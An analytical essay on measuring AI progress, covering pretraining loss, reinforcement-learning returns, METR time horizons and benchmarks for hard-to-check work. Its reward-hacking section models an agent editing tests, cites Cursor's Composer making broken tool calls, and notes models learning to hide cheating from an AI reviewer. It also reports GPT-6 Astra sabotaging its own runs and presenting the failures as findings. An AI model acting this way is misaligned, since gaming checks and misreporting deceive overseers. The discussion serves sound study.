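Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If q is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, the loss is the average of −ln q, so a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero. (Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.)

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training computation, C, increases, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Companies were willing to spend so much on larger training runs because the returns are predictable, but those returns diminish quickly.

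A small fall in loss can still make a large difference to an agent's performance. Once a model predicts most tokens well, much of the remaining loss comes from the few that are hard to predict, such as the next step in a proof or the line of code that fixes a bug. But nobody has a formula for converting loss into the length of task an agent can complete, and over the past three years the two have not always changed together.

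### Returns to reinforcement learning

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. Yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, didn't speed up after reasoning models arrived. Models work on it without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has neglected, although Epoch also had too little data from before reasoning models to be sure.

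In an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argued that gains like o3's would soon become too expensive. He compared two charts OpenAI published with o1 of its accuracy on a high-school mathematics contest. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the training line was about half as steep, so a gain that took 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more training.

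Ord thought companies hadn't noticed the cost because reinforcement learning had started from almost nothing. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by only 9% if it makes up 1% of the budget, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it makes up half. It already made up about half for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Ord estimated that companies had increased reinforcement learning roughly a million-fold while at most doubling their total training costs, and he thought they couldn't do this again.

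*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used a similar argument to make a forecast. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computation. By November 2026 this hadn't happened. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, though the slowdown could yet come in 2027.

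Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, even though growth has continued. His charts came from one early model and one contest, and they show what happens when a developer adds computation without changing the method. Developers have since changed the method by building better training environments and making scores more reliable. They also found gains elsewhere, including in pretraining, which had hardly improved at OpenAI for nearly three years.

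### Returns to thinking longer and to working in parallel

OpenAI's o1 chart suggests that extra thinking gives better returns than extra training, but a company pays for training once and for a longer chain of thought every time somebody uses the model. If an agent needs 100 times as much computation on each task, that may be acceptable for proving a famous theorem but far too expensive for handling a refund request.

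An agent can also use more computation by making many attempts at once. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at each problem in a set of real software repairs. At least one attempt succeeded on 56% of the problems, compared with 16% for a single attempt. The gains are smaller without tests to identify the good attempt. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark with 6 samples per puzzle and 88% with 1,024.

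As with voting, repeated attempts help only if the outcome varies between them. METR found that, on tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A handful of parallel attempts, with a perfect way of choosing among them, would therefore raise its success rate from about a half to about two-thirds. With the β of 0.6 from METR's early results, that gain equals only a little more than one doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83% of cases, every run by a model on a task had the same outcome, whereas independent runs would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

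Agents can also split up a task and work on the parts in parallel. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal research test, and that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Research is easy to split up because one helper can read about suppliers while another reads about prices. It is hard to share the work of fixing a complex program, because each repair exposes the next problem. METR's long tasks are meant to capture this step-by-step kind of work, so adding helpers can greatly increase how much work agents get through in a day without lengthening their horizon much.

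### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between the two, was the exception. Almost all of OpenAI's other progress in those years came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

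The loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 in the previous three and a quarter years. Under standard scaling laws, each further gain should come more slowly.

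Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the size of the tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a program into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 80, a model that predicts the whole program equally well with either will have a 25% higher loss per token with the second. This could hide some improvement in 2024, but it can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

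In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a less exciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated and used computing power it already had. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the fairest comparison is with the whole period since 2022, when the loss fell by about 0.05 a year. The recent rate is still about three times that average, but much of it would be a one-time gain from catching up.

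Anthropic's data somewhat support gw's explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling before. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. If AI-assisted research had caused most of OpenAI's break, we would expect a clearer break at Anthropic too, since Anthropic's models write most of its code.

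### Why other measures show no such break

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which each combine many benchmarks into one score, show no break in early 2026, although a sudden large improvement in predicting text might be expected to make scores rise faster. In a December 5 research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of thought. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes, and both indexes let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models have relied on text prediction and the use of many tokens in different proportions over time.

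For example, almost all the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from better use of output tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) similarly writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss, which measures only the first stage of training.

If METR's explanation is right, pretraining sped up while overall progress stayed steady, so another source of progress must have slowed down. The returns to reinforcement learning may therefore have begun to shrink in 2026, as Ord predicted, just as pretraining recovered and took its place. Alternatively, loss on OpenAI's code may be a poor guide to general ability, in which case there is nothing to explain. Companies would help settle this by publishing the scores they already have for models before and after reinforcement learning.

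### Better algorithms

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run with 10²⁶ operations achieves as much as one with 6 × 10²⁶ would have a year earlier.

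This supports the view that progress will continue, because a company can find a better algorithm without building a power station. But Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, progress in algorithms might slow too, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue.

A rough calculation shows how much progress could slow if companies stopped adding computation. Suppose that they use four times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms make it six times as effective. Effective computation then grows 24-fold a year. If horizons grow tenfold a year as a result, they rise as the 0.72 power of effective computation, since 24^0.72 is about 10. If computation then stayed constant while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, horizons would grow by a factor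 of 6^0.72, or about 3.7, each year and double every six and a half months. That is most of the way back to the seven-month pace of 2025, and the slowdown would be greater if algorithms also improved more slowly. The fourfold growth in computation is only an assumption, and the same power law may not hold for every kind of scaling.

Whether companies can keep buying more computation depends on their income. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company sped up.

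### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, is the most direct attempt to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates they calculate that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8.

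Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw that evidence, so its estimate deserves more trust than a company's own claim. But everyone else has to judge from a short series of model scores, which could have other explanations.

One explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration is that it may just be getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't rise then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. The field's leading edge hasn't accelerated twice, because Anthropic overtook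 OpenAI as OpenAI had earlier overtaken the others. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since agents were too weak to help much in 2024.

Another forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. The scores fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had already argued against a jump as the only explanation, and this version still includes a smaller acceleration. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. That makes it harder to credit AI with the jump, though researchers could use Mythos when building later models.

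These explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic has only caught up with a method that OpenAI adopted earlier, its progress should continue at about the present rate, or slow as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive. If its models are speeding up the research, the rate should keep rising. On METR's 3.6-month trend, the best public agents should have a horizon of about 60 hours by the end of March 2027 and about 200 hours by the end of September. Horizons well above those figures would be evidence that the models are speeding up the research, if METR can find enough tasks of that length to measure them.

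## Work with no quick way to check the answer

METR's time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, which much office work doesn't have. A test shows within a minute whether an agent has fixed the shop's delivery-date function, but it may take a year of sales to find out whether the agent's returns policy keeps customers coming back. By then, a price rise or a new competitor may have affected sales more than the policy did.

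This is a problem for training as well as for measurement, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 scored attempts to teach a model one skill. If an automated test takes a minute per attempt, the scoring takes about 167 hours of computer time, which the developer can spread over many machines and finish within an hour. If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs two hours to judge each attempt, the scoring costs $2 million. Some work, such as writing a shop's returns policy, has to be tried out before anyone can score it, and a developer can't try 10,000 policies on one shop.

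### Random errors and systematic errors

Scores that come from people also contain mistakes. Suppose a judge has to label each attempt good or bad and is right with probability q. On average, a good attempt then scores higher than a bad one by:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so training with the 60% judge would take about 25 times as many attempts as training with a perfect one. But if the judge's mistakes are random, the model still learns the right thing eventually.

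Mistakes that always go in the same direction are worse than random ones, because extra attempts don't cancel them out. If raters favour longer answers, as Douglas said they do, the model will learn to write longer answers however many raters the developer hires. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model scores well by exploiting a fault in the check instead of doing the task.

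A simple model of reinforcement learning shows when this takes over. Suppose an agent sometimes makes an honest attempt to repair the delivery-date function, which passes the test with probability a, and sometimes edits the test instead, which passes with probability b. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of cheating attempts to honest ones by:

e^(η(b − a))

Here η sets how strongly training responds to the score. If honest repairs pass 30% of the time, edited tests pass 95% of the time and η is 1, the ratio of cheating to honest repairs nearly doubles each round. An agent that starts by cheating in one of every thousand attempts will cheat in most attempts after 11 rounds. But if honest repairs passed 98% of the time, training would slowly make cheating rarer. A faulty check therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom pass.

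In one real case, Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls when it expected to fail. A less obvious problem is that ordinary software tests can pass code that isn't good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A model trained only on those tests would get the same reward for changes that maintainers accept and changes that they reject, so training would not teach it the difference.

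Developers can have another model look for cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that detected many cases. But if a developer then trains the model to avoid what the reviewer catches, the reviewer becomes another imperfect check, which the model may learn to pass by cheating without writing about it.

### METR's judgment tasks

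In November, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's tests, because research takes judgment about what is worth doing. METR's staff had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, but the newest models came much closer than their predecessors. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and that Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar", although a design can evidently reach that bar and still not be worth using.

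In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and the model both rate each argument, and the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. Even a test of judgment like this has to rely on a check that a model could learn to satisfy. A model could gain points by learning the experts' tastes, and it would lose points for disagreeing with them even when it was right.

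METR has only a few judgment tasks, and the human completion times for its new set are mostly estimates. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but that much more work was needed.

METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Choosing a good measure is the part of research that Wu thought Patel had underestimated.

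By September, METR (2026) had judged the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on one AI research competition and information from Anthropic. It still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Epoch's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its employees do. In February Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

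*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version that Epoch ran in October with six leading models. This version covers five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather the background they need and use tools. Epoch grades the results against a rubric, a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task.

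The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a clean one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

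In November Epoch tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, reports Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A score of 65% doesn't mean agents are 65% of the way to doing the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each.

| Chance of meeting one requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
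|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On these assumptions, scores could rise for a long time before Epoch could hand over many tasks, and then it could hand over a lot of them quickly. But some requirements are harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be meeting mostly the easy ones, such as suggesting promising research directions, and missing harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment someone could run. If so, scores could level off well below 100%.

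The test also measures more than judgment. Epoch's designer had learned the house style at work, but the model had to infer it from examples in one session. So some of the failures may come from agents' inability to learn on the job, and a new employee might make a few of the same mistakes.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 23% in March and 46% in October. The tasks came from work that its researchers gave to agents, not from a fixed set of test questions. Lack of computation is unlikely to explain all the failures, since Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

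How easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain how well agents did it. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%), which requires some judgment about whether an odd result matters. They did worst at writing the code that serves models to users (25%), although code is the standard example of checkable work.

One likely reason is that serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and has to fit into a large existing system where some faults appear only under heavy use. Monitoring involves more repetition and familiar warning signs. Both may be testable in principle, but someone has to write the tests, and writing one that reproduces the load of millions of users on serving code is much more work than writing one for the shop's dates.

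### Naam's comparison

Naam, an author and investor, measured the gap between benchmarks and such in-house data. He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the models OpenAI and Google use into METR-style horizons, then compared these with the horizons implied by the companies' own data. At 80% success, the in-house horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The converted horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario gave horizons more than 110 times as long as the companies' own.

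Naam blames how people build benchmarks. A program usually has to grade the answers, so benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

Some of the gap comes from the conversion. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model on September 1, but METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. The index also averages different abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scores 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a horizon estimated from the model's overall score is probably too long.

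The gap is still large if we use METR's own measurements instead of the conversion. If the best models' 80% horizon is one-fifth of 27 hours, or 5.4 hours, it is about 20 times OpenAI's figure and 36 times Google's. If it is only one-eleventh, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is about 9 times OpenAI's figure and 16 times Google's. These comparisons are rough, partly because the best public model may not be the one each company was using.

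The larger problem is that METR and OpenAI measure task time differently. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to repair METR's own code. OpenAI's estimates presumably describe how long a task would take one of its researchers, who knows the project well. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, a 16-minute job there would take an outsider between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. That alone would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

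Naam also responds to critics who say that some in-house tasks may have been impossible. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a busy researcher may ask for something that nobody could do with the files provided. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, then to succeed on 80% of all tasks an agent has to succeed on this share of the rest:

0.8 / (1 − u)

If 15% of tasks are impossible (u = 15%), the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve from METR's early results, it can do that only on tasks about one-fifth as long as those it could complete 80% of the time if every task were possible. If u is above 20%, the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore make the horizon very short.

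The 9- and 16-minute horizons both fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder for models. If the same is true of in-house work, a small gain in ability would make these horizons much longer, and the ratios would overstate how much the agents still need to improve.

These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. But they could explain most of the gap without a large difference in how well agents handle real work. Naam is still right about the practical question, because a manager who reads about a 27-hour horizon and expects an agent to do any three-day job will be disappointed, whatever the reason for the gap.

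### Todd's reply

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies to people who think AI is improving only in fields such as mathematics and coding. He argues that they confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

Being two years behind means catching up soon only if progress is fast. Suppose AI is L years behind on hard-to-check work and improves there at a fraction s of its speed on checkable work. If both speeds stay constant, it will reach today's level on checkable work in this many years:

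L / s

If AI agents are two years behind on hard-to-check work, reaching their current level on easily checked work would take two years if they improve equally fast at both, four years if they improve half as fast at hard-to-check work, and eight if a quarter as fast. At half speed, the gap would also grow by six months every year. Todd's argument therefore needs evidence of how fast agents improve at hard-to-check work, and test results from a single month can't provide it.

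His best evidence is LMCA, the set of rated arguments. Models have improved steadily on it since 2023, and if that trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. He reports similar results from a test in which people grade models' comments on research notes about AI alignment.

Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, meaning here skill at choosing experiments. Models design experiments to improve a particular result, such as a smaller model's performance on a task, and a model with better taste gets the same result with less computation. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. The benchmark shows that part of a vague skill can be measured, which supports Todd's claim that checkability is a matter of degree. But the models are given the goal, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would choose a worthwhile one.

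On Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd's two scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison may not be exact.

Some of his other examples show how much people use AI rather than how good it is. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, up from almost nothing in 2023, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. By those figures, the average such book earns less than half as much as the average other book. The increase could be mostly cheap, mediocre books.

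In January the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called most of AI's output garbage. Four months later he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance used to do in weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, but he had been a sceptic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the technology can do.

### Which measurements cover the rate

| Measurement | Level in late 2026 | Evidence about the rate |
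|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations for METR | No design that the staff considered useful | From "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Below people | Steady gains for three years, with parity in early 2028 on trend |
| Epoch's work tasks | No model met the standard | Little so far, with two rounds about a month apart |
| OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours | 46% completed | 23% seven months earlier |
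| Harvey's legal tasks | About 16% completed | None in March |
| Creative writing | Readers of a *New York Times* quiz chose AI's text over famous authors' more than half the time | Steady gains when people compare models side by side |

None of these measurements suggests that progress has stopped, but they don't establish that AI is improving as fast at hard-to-check work as at mathematics and coding. Todd accepts that it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, and hasn't shown that it extends to other work.

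Comparing the speed of progress across such different tests is also hard in principle. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 0% to 16% on legal tasks might take a large or small improvement, depending on how many tasks were just out of reach.

OpenAI's data allow a rough comparison because they give success rates at a fixed length of task, as METR's do. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success rises by β for each doubling of the horizon. Between March and October it rose by:

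ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.23 / 0.77) = 1.05

If β is 0.6, as in METR's early results, that is 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one doubling every four months. METR's trend on checkable tasks is one doubling every 3.6 months. By this calculation, agents improved almost as fast on OpenAI's everyday research work as on benchmarks.

The calculation is uncertain because β may differ for in-house tasks and because the tasks themselves changed. OpenAI says its agents are handling increasingly complex work. If so, 46% understates their progress. But researchers may also have learned which jobs not to give agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved.

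Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about the rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecast horizons, and that its gap with *AI 2027* roughly tripled. Since OpenAI's horizon did grow, the horizon in *AI 2027* must have more than tripled in those four months, which is faster than METR's trend. The widening gap is therefore good evidence that *AI 2027* was too optimistic, but weak evidence that agents are improving slowly. Impossible requests also distort the 80% horizon more than the other figures.

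It is generally easier to measure how fast agents are improving here than how capable they are, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data showed. OpenAI's data may also measure the rate of improvement more reliably than the level of ability, as long as its estimates of human time are off by the same factor every month.

If models keep improving on judgment tasks at this pace, poor judgment will look less like a limit of current training methods and more like an engineering problem. Todd thinks some of what models learn from checkable work carries over to judgment tasks, so he expects today's methods to work on them too, only more slowly. He thinks four more years of existing trends would probably produce superhuman AI for many of these tasks.

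He also thinks it could happen much sooner, perhaps within a year, if AI finds learning algorithms that need less experience, because progress on that task can probably be checked. For example, researchers could count how many attempts a model needs to master an unfamiliar game. This argument has the same weakness as Patel's argument for automated research. A better algorithm would lower the count, but a player sees the score after every attempt. The shop's owner has only one year of sales and can't see what another returns policy would have done.
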